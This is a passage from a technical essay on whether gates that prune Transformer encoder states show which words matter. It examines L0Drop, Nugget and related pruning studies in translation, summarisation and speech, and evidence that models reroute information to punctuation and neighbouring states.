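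The information-theoretic argument predicts which tokens can do without a state of their own, but not which words a translator could overlook. Specifying whether a sentence is negated, for example, takes at most one bit, and less on average because most sentences are not negated. Negation is therefore among the easiest facts for an encoder to move from one state to another, even though losing it does some of the worst damage to the meaning.

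### Gates inside the encoder

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the encoder would drop the states at function words early, as it could if they were useless for translation. They placed gates after every encoder layer instead of only the last, with λ = 0.2. From the first layer to the sixth, the sparsity rates were 0.0%, 0.0%, 8.6%, 8.6%, 8.7% and 34.0%. The model scored 26.74 BLEU, 0.3 below the model with the same λ and gates only after the last layer.

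After two layers, training had not closed any gate for good. The three nearly equal rates that follow suggest that the same positions stay closed from the third layer to the fifth, though the paper doesn't identify them. At least 74% of the states that the last gates closed were still open one layer earlier. Zhang and colleagues believe that the encoder relies on low-level information, including the words themselves, to "understand" the sentence fully, and that only some of the final states are disposable. This limits the first reading considerably, because a word whose final state is pruned has usually taken part in almost all of the encoding and still influences the other states.

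Some encoders can be pruned at an early layer. *MrT5* (Kallini, Murty and colleagues, 2024) adds a single gate at an early layer of ByT5, a model that reads text as raw bytes. The gate computes a value between −30 and 0 for each position and adds it to that position's attention scores in all later encoder layers and in cross-attention. At −30, other positions effectively cannot attend to it. At test time, the model removes every position whose gate value is below −15. This shortened sequences by up to 75%, with accuracy comparable to ByT5's on XNLI (a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another), question answering and character-level tasks. That comparison did not include translation. Bytes are also much smaller units than subword tokens, and an encoder may need only a layer or two to combine the bytes of a word. This alone could explain the difference between the two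 papers.

Kallini and colleagues also ran toy experiments, which are the clearest test of what a closed gate can mean because the right answer is known. They trained tiny models, with three encoder and three decoder layers, on random strings of 64 characters. In one task, the model had to copy the string without its vowels. It learned to delete exactly the vowels and got 99.92% of the strings completely right. The first reading is correct here, because the gates closed at the characters that the output didn't need.

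In another task, the model had to copy the string but write "D" wherever "ABC" occurred. With a strong enough penalty, it deleted every "B", as well as the "C" in each "ABC". Yet the output depends on every "B", because inside "ABC" it determines whether to write "D", and anywhere else the model has to copy it. The model still got 99.19% of the strings completely right and 99.98% of the individual characters, so it must have taken the necessary information from the states that remained. Someone who doesn't already know the task can't tell from the mask that the vowels deleted in the first task were irrelevant and the "B"s deleted in this one were essential.

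### Keeping one state in ten

The evidence so far at least agrees that when gates have to close, they close at punctuation first. Qin and Van Durme found nearly the reverse. Their model, Nugget, also passes a subset of encoder states to the decoder, but it keeps a fixed fraction. A small network scores every position, and the model keeps, for example, the highest-scoring 10%. The cross-attention also uses these scores, so training can raise the score of a state that the decoder attends to heavily. Qin and Van Durme started from a translation model with 602 million parameters. They trained one version on English-Chinese documents of up to 128 subword tokens and another to reproduce its English input.

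With only one state in ten, the second version could reproduce its input almost word for word. In both versions, most of the states kept were at commas, full stops, conjunctions and prepositions. Qin and Van Durme report a similar pattern in nine other languages. The kept states are a poor list of the words that matter for translation, because a Chinese translation is unlikely to depend mainly on the punctuation and function words of its English source.

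A better explanation seems to be that the state at a comma summarises the phrase that the comma ends. In the version that reproduces English, Qin and Van Durme gave the decoder only one surviving state at a time and found that the words just before that state became more probable.

Both models usually prune "the". It accounts for 5.2% of the tokens but only 0.7% of the surviving states in Nugget, so its state survives a little over 1% of the time, compared with 10% for an average token. The models differ on punctuation, probably because of how many states each may keep and when it chooses them. L0Drop keeps more than half of the states at moderate λ, so it can keep those of most content words and only has to fit in the information from minor tokens such as function words and punctuation. A model that keeps one state in ten has to pack about ten tokens into each, and the end of a phrase is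 a sensible place to do so. Nugget also chooses after the third of twelve encoder layers and marks the chosen positions, so the remaining nine layers can collect information there. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this explanation remains a guess. But the order in which L0Drop prunes evidently doesn't show which words matter in translation generally.

### Translation models since 2021

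The L0Drop results date from 2020 and 2021 and come from small models. The base Transformer has about 65 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the model behind Nugget. According to *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026), large language models now outperform smaller models built only for translation. Most large language models have only a decoder, so they have no encoder states to gate.

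Encoder-decoder translation models are still in use, but nobody appears to have repeated the L0Drop experiments on a current one. Recent work prunes other things. The paper on translation specialists removes whole "experts", parts of a large network that each process only some of the tokens. *Efficient Multilingual Neural Machine Translation via Corpus-Driven Vocabulary Pruning* (2026) cuts the vocabulary of multilingual models from over 128,000 tokens to between about 10,000 and 26,000 for English-Arabic. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a successor of the MrT5 gate in a recent encoder-decoder model, T5Gemma 2, but to delete parts of images.

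*Understanding Transformer Encoder-Decoder Representations through Bernoulli Dropout* (Chen, 2026) reports the nearest recent experiment on translation. Chen erased randomly chosen numbers within the vectors that pass from encoder to decoder, instead of whole states chosen by a learned gate, and tested the model on English-French. BLEU again fell sharply beyond a threshold. Random erasure doesn't target any kind of word, so tolerance of moderate losses followed by a sudden drop doesn't by itself show that the missing parts were the unimportant ones. For L0Drop, that evidence has to come from the types of token that lose their states. It is unknown whether a larger, more recent translation model would show the same order.

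## What gates keep in long documents and speech

A translation has to convey nearly everything in its source, so when a translation model closes a gate, the most likely explanations are that the decoder can predict the missing content or that the encoder has moved it to another state. In summarisation and speech, there are two more possible explanations, neither of which requires the encoder to move information. A summary leaves out most of its document, so a gate may close at a sentence because nothing in it belongs in the summary. Long documents and recordings also repeat information, so a gate may close at one copy of a fact because another copy is kept.

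Long documents and speech are a natural test for compression. *DeCAL Tokenwise Compression* (2025), for example, evaluates its method on summarisation and question answering because both depend on a lot of context. But a closed gate is harder to interpret in these inputs because it has four possible explanations.

### News articles and Wikipedia summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested L0Drop on two summarisation datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs news articles averaging 791 words with summaries averaging about 63 words. WikiSum pairs Wikipedia summaries averaging 121 words with paragraphs from other documents on the same subject. The model receives the 40 highest-ranked paragraphs as one long text.

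With λ = 0.3, the gates closed 47.6% of the encoder states on CNN/Daily Mail, and ROUGE-L fell from 36.88 to 36.51. On WikiSum they closed 71.5%, and ROUGE-L fell from 39.20 to 38.75. Decoding became 1.21 times as fast on CNN/Daily Mail and 1.65 times as fast on WikiSum.

WikiSum, at 71.5% sparsity, is the only task near the top of the paper's headline range of 40–70%. No other task in the main results exceeds 47.6%. Zhang and colleagues plot quality against a range of sparsity rates for CNN/Daily Mail and translation, but they report only one setting for WikiSum, so it is unclear whether 71.5% is close to the point where WikiSum summaries get much worse.

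The news result is surprising because the gates close 47.6% of states, almost the same as the 46.7% for English-German translation at the same λ, even though a 63-word summary omits most of a 791-word article. Part of the reason is probably that Zhang and colleagues cut each article to its first 400 subword tokens. This removes more than half of an average article before encoding, and news articles usually put their main points first. About 210 of the 400 states still stay open, which is more than three for every word of the summary. On WikiSum, where the limit is 2,048 tokens, up to about 580 states stay open for 121 words. The open states therefore cover more than the content of the summary. The decoder also has to select what to include, and this may require information from sentences that the summary omits.

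Zhang and colleagues attribute the high sparsity on WikiSum to overlap between the paragraphs. If a word is redundant, the encoder doesn't need to reroute its information, so its state is easier to prune. Suppose three paragraphs all give a politician's birth year. The decoder needs the year only once, so the gates can close at two of the copies without losing information.

Even here, the encoder's self-attention has to make the states of the three copies differ, because identical states would get identical gates. It could, for instance, mark the later copies as repeats.

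Overlap is a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't test it. The gates may instead have closed mainly in the lowest-ranked paragraphs because these were irrelevant. One test would be to remove the duplicated content from the input, which should lower the sparsity rate if overlap is the cause. Zhang and colleagues analysed the types of pruned tokens only for English-German, so it is unknown whether punctuation and function words are also pruned first in documents.

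### A few sentences at a time

In *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems*, Manakul and Gales (2021) let the encoder read the whole input but restricted the decoder to a subset of the source sentences. They tested BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, and LoBART, a version that accepts up to 4,096 tokens. At each output step, and separately in each decoder layer, they summed the cross-attention weights within each source sentence, averaged over the heads, and let the decoder attend only to the sentences with the highest totals. The table shows roughly how many sentences the decoder needed to match the ROUGE scores of unrestricted attention.

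| Dataset | Type of text | Average sentences per document | Sentences needed at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | News | 28.7 | 5 |
| XSum | News, with very short summaries | 17.4 | 10 |
| Spotify Podcast | Podcast transcripts | 330.8 | 30 |
| arXiv | Scientific papers | 237.0 | 30 |

The average podcast transcript and the average scientific paper both exceed LoBART's input limit, so the decoder had fewer sentences available than the table suggests. The decoder needs more sentences for XSum than for CNN/Daily Mail, even though XSum's articles are shorter. Manakul and Gales attribute this to XSum's more abstractive summaries, which copy less of the original wording.

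On CNN/Daily Mail, restricting the decoder to five sentences at each step lowered ROUGE-L from 40.99 to 40.81. With five random sentences it was 36.07, so it matters which ones the decoder can read. The selection can change at every step and in every layer, so the decoder may read most of the article over a whole summary. In L0Drop, the same mask applies to all output words. A model could therefore need only five sentences at any one step but half of the encoder states overall.

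Ranking sentences this way requires computing all the attention weights, so it saves no time. Manakul and Gales therefore trained a small network to predict the ranking. When they trained this network together with the decoder, the model reached a ROUGE-L of 40.70 using five sentences.

The decoder would seem to need far more sentences if judged by attention weights alone. The top five sentences received only about half of the total weight, and it took 25 to reach 90%. Manakul and Gales suggest that much of the remaining weight goes to tokens such as full stops, whose vectors are small and add little to what the decoder receives.

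They also fine-tuned BART to concentrate its attention on fewer sentences. With a mild penalty for spreading attention, the model scored 41.19 on the best five sentences, slightly above the original. On five random sentences it scored 24.00, and a stronger penalty reduced this to 17.69. Random selection had lowered the original model's score by about 5 points, but it lowered the mildly penalised model's by 17. Training for sparsity had made the model much more dependent on particular sentences. Similarly, some of the dependence on open states in L0Drop may be a product of the training that closed the others.

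The experiments offer only limited evidence on whether a sentence's position in the document matters. In one CNN/Daily Mail example, the decoder attends mostly to sentences 1, 2 and 13. The first two fit the news convention of putting the main points first, but a rule that kept only the first five sentences would have missed the thirteenth. Manakul and Gales did not test such a rule, so we don't know how well selecting sentences by position alone would work.

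For longer documents, *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (2022) used gradients to measure how strongly each input token affects a summary. The effect was fairly uniform across the document, which gives no sign that these models rely mainly on the opening. A decoder could still concentrate on a few sentences at a time, as long as those sentences change as it writes.

Summarisers can also work with fewer decoder layers attending to the encoder states. *Investigating Efficiently Extending Transformers for Long Input Summarization* (2022) removed cross-attention from some decoder layers after pretraining, then fine-tuned the model. Summary quality fell only slightly.

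### Gates on speech

Speech repeats itself on a much smaller scale. A common method cuts a recording into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows share 60% of their audio. A word spans many windows, and a pause can too. But a transcript must include every word, so a model can't ignore long stretches of speech the way a summariser can ignore a paragraph. *NPUsper* (2026) found that in OpenAI's Whisper, the cross-attention for content tokens focuses on a short stretch of audio that moves forward with the recording.

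In their 2020 follow-up to L0Drop, Zhang and colleagues applied the gates to speech translation. They trained an encoder and decoder to transcribe English speech, then inserted gates between the two and trained for another 5,000 steps. They then froze the encoder and the gates and trained a new encoder and decoder to translate from the states that remained. This procedure fits the gates to transcription, on the assumption that anything irrelevant to transcription is also irrelevant to translation.

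One version had gates only over time, as in L0Drop. Another also had a gate for each of the 512 numbers in a state, shared across all time steps and recordings. These feature gates shrank as λ rose but never reached zero at any λ from 0.1 to 0.8, so they weighted the features without pruning any. The gates over time closed at about 60% of time steps with λ = 0.1 and at over 85% with the largest values.

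Zhang and colleagues then tested translation from English talks into eight languages and from English audiobooks into French. With about 84% of time steps pruned, BLEU rose by an average of 1.34 with gates over time alone and 1.60 with both kinds of gates. In the main text experiments, closing gates had always reduced quality.

### Why pruning improved translation

The English-German results help to separate possible causes, because Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping every sixth state regardless of its content.

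| States passed to the translation encoder | Time steps removed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 20.67 |
| Every sixth | 83.3% | 21.14 |
| Selected by gates over time | 84.4% | 21.57 |
| Selected by gates over time, with feature gates | 85.1% | 22.38 |

Keeping every sixth state gained 0.47 BLEU, about half as much as the gates over time, without using any information about which states matter. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shorter sequence skips some noise and makes it easier to learn which parts of the source correspond to which target words. Selecting states with the gates gained another 0.43. The feature gates added 0.81 without removing anything, but German is unusual here, and their average gain across all nine tests was only 0.26. Each figure comes from a single score, so exactly how much each part contributed is uncertain.

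Transcription, the task on which the gates were trained, kept about 95% of its accuracy, so the closed states still held some information useful for it. The transcription model had first learned to use all the states and then lost most of them, whereas the translation encoder and decoder trained on the short sequence throughout. Easier learning is therefore a likely cause of much of the improvement in translation.

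If pruning improves the output, a closed gate may not mean that the state contributed little, because a model can rely on a state that makes its output worse. A penalty for open gates would tend to close the gate at such a state, as well as gates at states that make no difference, and the mask would look the same either way.

The surviving states are also less informative about individual words in speech than in text. Longer spoken words kept more states, but this was equally true when a fixed rule kept every sixth state. The gates spread their selection more evenly over the recording than the fixed rule did. Zhang and colleagues did not sort the surviving states by part of speech, so there is no speech equivalent of the finding in text that content words outlast function words.

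### Speech models without retraining

Speech models can do without many of their encoder states, even without gates or further training. In *Stride-k Subsampling*, Cho, Choi and Kim (2026) kept only every second, third or fourth encoder state of unmodified Whisper models. For the largest model on clean read speech, the word error rate was 4.31% with all states, 4.30% with every second, 4.69% with every third and 5.47% with every fourth. Error rates rose more for smaller models and harder recordings. On volunteers' recordings made under varied conditions, the largest model's error rate rose from 11.66% to 12.70% with every second state and 16.26% with every fourth.

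When Cho and colleagues instead kept every third vector before the Transformer encoder, the error rate on clean speech was 16.20%, compared with 4.69% when they did so after the encoder. Part of the difference may be because the encoder had not been trained on input with such gaps. The encoder also seems to spread information over neighbouring positions. The similarity between two vectors declines steadily with distance before the encoder, while after it the similarity drops over the first two steps and then stays nearly flat.

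This experiment selects the surviving states by position alone. Shifting the pattern by one state would presumably work about as well. If so, hardly any single state is essential, though the model needs some state from each neighbourhood. Ordinary training produces this spread of information across neighbouring states without a penalty to encourage it, so a high sparsity rate in speech doesn't by itself show that L0Drop has caused the encoder to reroute information.

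How useful a state is also depends on which others are kept. Gibier, Duroselle and colleagues (2025), in *Segmentwise Pruning in Audio-Language Models*, pruned the audio states that two unmodified models pass to a language model. They ranked each state by the attention it received from other positions in the last encoder layer, and found that the top states were often close together. Keeping the top-ranked half lowered Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy on questions about speech from 66% to 57%. When they still kept half of the states but took the top ones from each of ten segments of the recording, accuracy was 65%. When they kept only a quarter, accuracy with the segment method fell to 57% on speech but stayed at 74% on music.

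Pruning also raised some scores here. With a quarter of the states kept, the other model, Qwen2-Audio, improved from 0.39 to 0.48 on one captioning test, which measures agreement with captions written by people. Easier learning can't explain this because nothing was retrained. Gibier and colleagues suggest that pruning gives the language model a cleaner signal. The effect is not general, though, since Audio Flamingo 3 scored slightly lower on the same test.

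### When the decoder needs the audio

All of these methods except the sentence selection use one set of states for the entire output. *Context-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Large Speech Foundation Models* (Someki, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2025) trains gates that can change from one output token to the next. The gates control whole components of the speech model OWSM, and for each token they can turn off cross-attention in some decoder layers. They therefore show when the decoder uses the audio, but not which encoder states it needs.

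On German speech recognition, the decoder used cross-attention more for tokens that begin a word than for tokens that continue one. For example, it used more for "wollen", which starts a word, than for "struktur", which continued a longer one. The comparison covered 27,032 word-initial tokens and 30,667 others. Someki and colleagues report only that the difference is statistically significant, but with so many tokens even a small difference can be significant. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen word-initial token uses more cross-attention than a randomly chosen continuing token about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, where no difference would give 50%.

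The likely reason is that the rest of a word is easier to guess than its beginning, which probably also explains why L0Drop tends to keep the first pieces of source words. The pieces are in the input for L0Drop and in the output here, so the effects differ, but both findings support this explanation.

In the encoder, Someki and colleagues used gates to skip individual time steps within components. In an example they plot, the first layer processes almost every time step, while later layers skip most of the silence. Adding information about the speaker's voice to these gates raised average translation quality to 13.5 BLEU, compared with 10.7 for a fully fine-tuned model without gates. As in the earlier speech experiments, translation improved but transcription got slightly worse, with the word error rate rising from 12.6% to 12.8%. Someki and colleagues suggest that decoder gates may act as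 a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. That could matter here because there were only about 20 hours of training speech per language, but the encoder gates alone produced the largest gain.

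## The second reading: gates show where a retrained model stores information

When a gate closes on an encoder state, the encoder may already have moved that state's content to another position. In that case, the mask shows where the retrained model stores information for the decoder, not which source words the output depends on. A model with only two input tokens is enough to show how different these two things can be.

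### A two-token counterexample

Suppose a model has to read two random letters and output the first one. Given "K T", the right output is "K", and the second letter never matters.

The encoder could leave each letter in the state at its own position. But self-attention lets position 2 take in information from position 1, so the encoder could also copy the first letter into state 2. The gate at state 1 can then close, because the decoder can read "K" from state 2. The table gives the loss for each mask at λ = 0.3, treating every gate as certain to be open or closed.

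| Open gates | Where the decoder finds the first letter | Prediction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | State 1 or state 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| State 1 only | State 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| State 2 only | State 2, after copying | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neither | Nowhere, so it guesses | 3.26 | 0 | 3.26 |

The two masks with one open gate have the same loss, so training could settle on either. If it ends up with only state 2 open, the gate is closed at the one letter that determines the output and open at a letter that has no effect. The model would still output "K" if "T" were replaced with any other letter.

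This model has input reliance on only the first letter and state reliance on only state 2. After retraining, it would not need a specific state, because the encoder can put the letter in either one.

The copying requires one vector to hold two tokens in a way that lets the decoder tell them apart. Adding the two token vectors together isn't enough, because "the tenant sued the landlord" and "the landlord sued the tenant" would then have the same sum. One solution is the tensor product representation, which combines each token's vector f with a vector r for its role or position:

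state = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b then turn the resulting grid into a vector of the right size. If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation can recover the token in each role. A cross-attention head computes values by applying a linear operation to each state, so in principle it could extract one token and ignore the other.

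McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks store information this way in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. One of their networks reverses lists of letters. Its encoder compresses the whole list into a single vector, which is all the decoder reads, and the network reversed every unseen test list correctly. They fitted the formula to the encoder's vectors, then gave the decoder the formula's output in place of those vectors. Across the networks they tried, this kind of replacement changed the behaviour little or not at all. Nobody appears to have fitted the formula to the states that L0Drop keeps, but the experiment shows that a decoder can work from a vector holding several tokens in order.

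### What an open or closed gate shows

A gate of exactly zero shows only that the decoder produced the output without the content of that state. The source token may still have been relevant, and the decoder may still have had access to its meaning. For example, the models trained by Kallini and colleagues deleted every "B" in a task where the output depended on every "B".

An open gate shows that the decoder received the state, possibly at reduced strength, but the decoder may not have used it. L0Drop computes the gates for every sentence with the same vector w, so a gate can open because similar states were useful in training, even if this one isn't useful in the current sentence. Even when the decoder uses the state, the information it uses may have come from a neighbouring token.

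The mask therefore accurately shows which positions the decoder can read, but not what information the encoder stored in them.

### Signs of rerouting in L0Drop

Zhang and colleagues conclude that L0Drop "relies on self-attention to reroute information from these to-be-pruned positions", so the content of closed states need not be lost. In the text classifiers of Bastings, Aziz and Titov, by contrast, the information from dropped words is lost, which they call desirable for interpretability but a problem for generating text. The paper that introduced the gates therefore already contains the main objection to reading them as a list of important words.

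Zhang and colleagues base their case for rerouting on two changes in attention, the first of which is in cross-attention. In the ordinary English-German model, 49.7% of source words received a summed weight below 0.6. In the model with 46.7% of its states closed, only 4.5% did, and the mean weight rose from 1.03 to 1.80. They take this to mean that the decoder spreads its attention more evenly over the retained states.

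Most of this change could occur without any rerouting. The weights for each output word sum to 1, so the mean over all source words can't reach 1.80 unless translations become much longer. The new figures must therefore cover only the retained states. If the gates had closed the 46.7% of states with the lowest attention and nothing else had changed, states below 0.6 would make up 3.0 of the remaining 53.3 percentage points, or 5.6% of the retained states. Redistributing the closed states' attention would lower this share further. The observed 4.5% is about what one would expect from removing states that the decoder already mostly ignored.

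The second change is in self-attention in the last encoder layer, where information could move just before the gates. Zhang and colleagues measured the entropy of this attention, which is higher when a position spreads its attention more widely. Entropy is 0 for a position that attends only to itself and log 4, or 1.39, for one that attends equally to four positions. The retained positions had higher entropy than the same positions in the ordinary model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder was putting more context into the states it kept.

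This evidence is closer to what rerouting predicts, but it is still indirect. Entropy measures how widely a position attends, not what information it takes in. Entropy was reportedly also higher at positions whose gates closed, where extra context would not help the decoder, so some of the increase may come from the additional training in general.

### Closing states by rule

The best evidence that translation models can move information comes from an experiment with a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether simple rules could replace the learned gates, so they closed states according to four fixed patterns:

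- The part-of-speech rule closed the types that the gates had pruned first, such as function words, punctuation and later pieces of words.
- The frequent-word rule closed the states of the 100 most frequent words.
- The rare-word rule did the reverse and closed the states of every word ranked below 452nd in frequency.
- The position rule closed every second state, whatever the token.

| States closed | English-German: share closed | BLEU | CNN/Daily Mail: share closed | ROUGE-L |
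|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27.59 | 0% | 36.88 |
| By learned gates | 46.7% | 27.06 | 47.6% | 36.51 |
| By part of speech | 46.7% | 27.11 | 39.6% | 35.57 |
| Frequent words | 42.1% | 26.98 | 47.8% | 35.67 |
| Every second position | 50.0% | 26.82 | 50.0% | 30.69 |
| Rare words | 44.7% | 26.42 | 39.0% | 27.89 |

The paper doesn't describe how these models were trained. Presumably Zhang and colleagues trained them with the rule in place, so that the encoder and decoder could adapt, and the argument that follows depends on that assumption.

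In translation, the choice of which states to close made little difference. With the same share of states closed, the part-of-speech rule did as well as the learned gates. The position rule scored only 0.24 BLEU below the gates, even though it ignores content and closed slightly more states.

In "Yesterday she did not sign the sublease.", the position rule keeps the states at "Yesterday", "did", "sign", "sub" and the full stop, and closes the one at "not". Starting the sentence with "But yesterday" moves every later token along by one, so the rule keeps "not" and closes "yesterday", "did", "sign" and "sub". Over a whole test set, it closes the states at roughly half of all content words. A translation can't leave out half of the content words, so the decoder must be getting their meaning from neighbouring states instead of the words' own positions. Some of that information may have been there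 before the gates were added, since by Ferrando and colleagues' measure, more than half of an average encoder state comes from other tokens.

This also weakens what looked like the best evidence for the first reading. With learned gates, BLEU starts to fall steeply at about 50% sparsity, just as the gates start to close at content words. But the position rule also closes gates at content words at 50% sparsity, and its BLEU score stays close to that of the learned gates. The steep fall is therefore more likely to happen because too few states of any kind are left.

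The rare-word rule, the most extreme case, would probably close the states at "sign", "sub" and "lease" in the example and leave the decoder with those at words like "she", "did" and "the". It scored 0.64 BLEU below the learned gates, a larger drop than for any other rule. Each figure is a single score, but this gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of states matters somewhat. Even so, the model reached 26.42 BLEU with the states at nearly all the distinctive words closed.

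### Why the choice matters more in summarisation

On CNN/Daily Mail, the same rules did far more damage. Compared with no pruning, the position rule lowered ROUGE-L by 6.19 points and the rare-word rule lowered it by 8.99, although it closed a smaller share of states. BLEU and ROUGE-L have different scales, so relative drops are easier to compare. The position rule lowered the translation score by 3% and the summarisation score by 17%.

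A summariser can apparently do without most of its encoder states as long as it keeps the right ones. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues report that learned gates which close about 70% of states lower ROUGE-L by 1.89 in summarisation, compared with a drop of 3.0 BLEU in translation.

Learned gates can keep the important sentences whole, while a fixed rule thins out every sentence equally. That difference may explain part of this result, but not all of it. The translation models coped well with having every sentence thinned out, so a summariser that moved information equally well should have coped too. I infer that the summariser moved less information.

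Training may be the reason, though no experiment has tested this. In translation, almost every source word has a counterpart in the reference, so the loss rises whenever the encoder fails to pass a word's content on. Most words in a news article have no counterpart in the summary, so the encoder gets much less training in passing their content on. Summarisation also has less training data. Its 287,227 training summaries average 63 words, or about 18 million in total, while the 4.5 million English-German pairs, at about 25 words each, contain over 100 million.

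Input length is another possible reason. The decoder has to find a name among up to 400 states, and this may be harder when the name is stored in the state of a neighbouring "the" or "said". Translating 400-token documents under the position rule would help to separate the two explanations. If quality did not drop, length would not be the main problem.

### Nugget keeps what L0Drop closes first

Nugget, the model by Qin and Van Durme that keeps only the highest-scoring encoder states, relies much more heavily on moving information. When it keeps one state in ten, it represents a 128-token document with only 13 states.

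Picking the highest scores provides no gradient, just like a plain 0/1 gate, so Qin and Van Durme also use the scores in cross-attention. Removing the scores from cross-attention after training made little difference. They also freeze the first three encoder layers, because the selection can become unstable if its inputs keep changing.

Nugget tends to keep punctuation, conjunctions and prepositions, which L0Drop prunes early. It selects the same types whether it is trained to translate or to reproduce its input, so the training objective doesn't explain the pattern. The small number of states it is allowed to keep is a more plausible cause. The starting point may also matter, because L0Drop begins with a trained Transformer whose decoder presumably already finds much of what it needs at the content words, so the gate at a comma can close with little loss. The rare-word rule forces a translation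 model into an arrangement more like Nugget's, and the model still translates fairly well. It can evidently store content at frequent words, even though the learned gates tend to close there.

The marks that Nugget adds at the chosen positions matter little. Qin and Van Durme tested the models on finding a document's paraphrase among 20 candidates and on finding a passage from the same Wikipedia article. A score of 100 means the right answer always ranked first. Without the marks, the score fell only from 96.69 to 96.29 on the first task and from 50.04 to 49.81 on the second.

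They also replaced the learned selection with two rules. One divides the text into equal chunks and keeps the last comma or full stop in each, and the other keeps the last token of each sentence.

| Selection | Share of states kept | Finding the paraphrase | Finding the related passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 10% | 96.69 | 50.04 |
| Last punctuation mark in each chunk | 10% | 95.56 | 42.41 |
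| Learned | 3.3% | 89.07 | 49.49 |
| Ends of sentences | 3.3% | 87.91 | 38.40 |

As with L0Drop, the choice of states matters more for some tasks than for others. Learned selection improved the paraphrase score by only about one point, but the passage score by 8 to 11 points.

### Punctuation as a store of context in language models

Recent work suggests that some decoder-only language models also store context at punctuation. Each position in these models can attend only to earlier ones, so the full stop is the first position where the whole sentence is available. This is an additional reason for context to be stored there, but it doesn't apply to Nugget, whose encoder attends in both directions.

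Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a copy of a language model to reconstruct the preceding text from the vectors at a single token. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation and worst from nouns. This shows that the information is present at those tokens, but not that the model uses it there.

They also deleted such tokens from the input. Without punctuation, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test that hides facts in long texts. However, deleting a comma changes the text as well as removing a place to store information, so the experiment measures how much the model relies on those tokens in its input and can't show where it stores context.

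In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) left the text intact and restricted what Llama-3-8B-Instruct could attend to. Each position could attend only to the first three tokens, the nearest 256 and all earlier separators, such as commas, full stops and line breaks. Without retraining, accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell only from 77.79% to 77.18%, although the model stored less than half the usual keys and values. When they removed the distant separators and enlarged the window to use the same amount of memory, accuracy fell to 70.89%.

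So the distant separators contain something useful, but perhaps not much detail. The prompt included eight worked examples, and the question probably fell within the nearest 256 tokens, so the separators may have supplied little more than the format of the examples. On a more demanding test, in which the model has to find one sentence in a long text, Chen and colleagues report that the method usually succeeds, while the version without separators fails.

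They also trained models with the restriction, which forces the content of each segment into its separator. This is close to what L0Drop does to an encoder. Keeping tokens at fixed intervals instead of separators gave significantly worse results, whereas in L0Drop's translation experiment a fixed interval did almost as well as the learned gates.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that models differ greatly in how much they rely on the vectors at punctuation marks. They fine-tuned GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. Then, one layer at a time, they zeroed either the vectors at full stops and question marks or all the others. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model needed the punctuation vectors and could answer from them alone. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers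 and none of Gemma's.

Even the GPT-2 result partly reflects position rather than punctuation. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was both necessary and sufficient, but it comes at the end of the prompt, where a left-to-right model normally produces its answer. Any token in that place might have been just as important. The full stops are better evidence of storage. They were necessary but not sufficient in GPT-2's first five layers. Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another prompt. GPT-2 and DeepSeek were most likely to answer according to the other prompt's first sentence when the swap was at layer 4. Swapping the vector hardly changed Gemma's answers at any layer.

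Engineers have started to use these patterns to save memory, but don't agree on how reliable they are. *SemantiCache* (2026) merges similar tokens between delimiters but keeps the delimiters' keys and values. *Every Cache Entry Earns Its Place* (2026) avoids using punctuation as its main signal because punctuation depends heavily on the input's format and doesn't directly indicate a change in the model's internal representation.

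### What the order of pruning still shows

A defender of the first reading can accept all of this and still argue that the order in which L0Drop closes its gates is informative. If the encoder can move content, the gates should close first where content is easiest to move. The order then shows which content the encoder can easily move or the decoder can easily predict.

Results from the pruning rules support this reply. In translation, closing the states of frequent words lowered BLEU by 0.61, while closing a similar share at rare words lowered it by 1.17. In summarisation, ROUGE-L fell by 1.21 and 8.99 respectively, even though the frequent-word rule closed more states. Pruning frequent words therefore reduced scores less in both tasks, as information theory predicts. The part-of-speech rule, which follows the gates' pattern in translation, also did better than the position rule in both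 tasks.

But this claim is much weaker than the original, since the information from a word like "not" may be both easy to move and essential. The order also depends on the model and its training, as Nugget's preference for commas shows.

The order also doesn't show whether the encoder moved the content or the decoder guessed it, but changing the input could. If the gate at "the" is closed, one can replace "the sublease" with "a sublease". If the gate at the article stays closed and the German changes from "den" to "einen", the decoder must have received information about the article by another route.

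## The third reading: only a mask fitted to an unchanged model explains it

On the third reading, explaining the ordinary Transformer requires freezing its weights and fitting only a mask. The gated model comes from 50,000 further steps of training, during which every weight could change. Replacing "the sublease" with "a sublease" can therefore show how the gated model chooses its German article, but not how the ordinary Transformer chose one before it had gates.

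Otherwise the mask can mislead, as in the earlier example where further training made the state at "did" dispensable. The closed gate correctly describes the retrained model but is badly wrong about the original. A mask that had to preserve the original model's output would leave that gate open.

De Cao and colleagues make the strongest case for this view with DiffMask (differentiable masking). It uses almost the same random gates as L0Drop, and Ivan Titov is an author of both papers. DiffMask explains an existing model, whereas Bastings, Aziz and Titov trained their classifiers with such gates.

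### How DiffMask fits a mask

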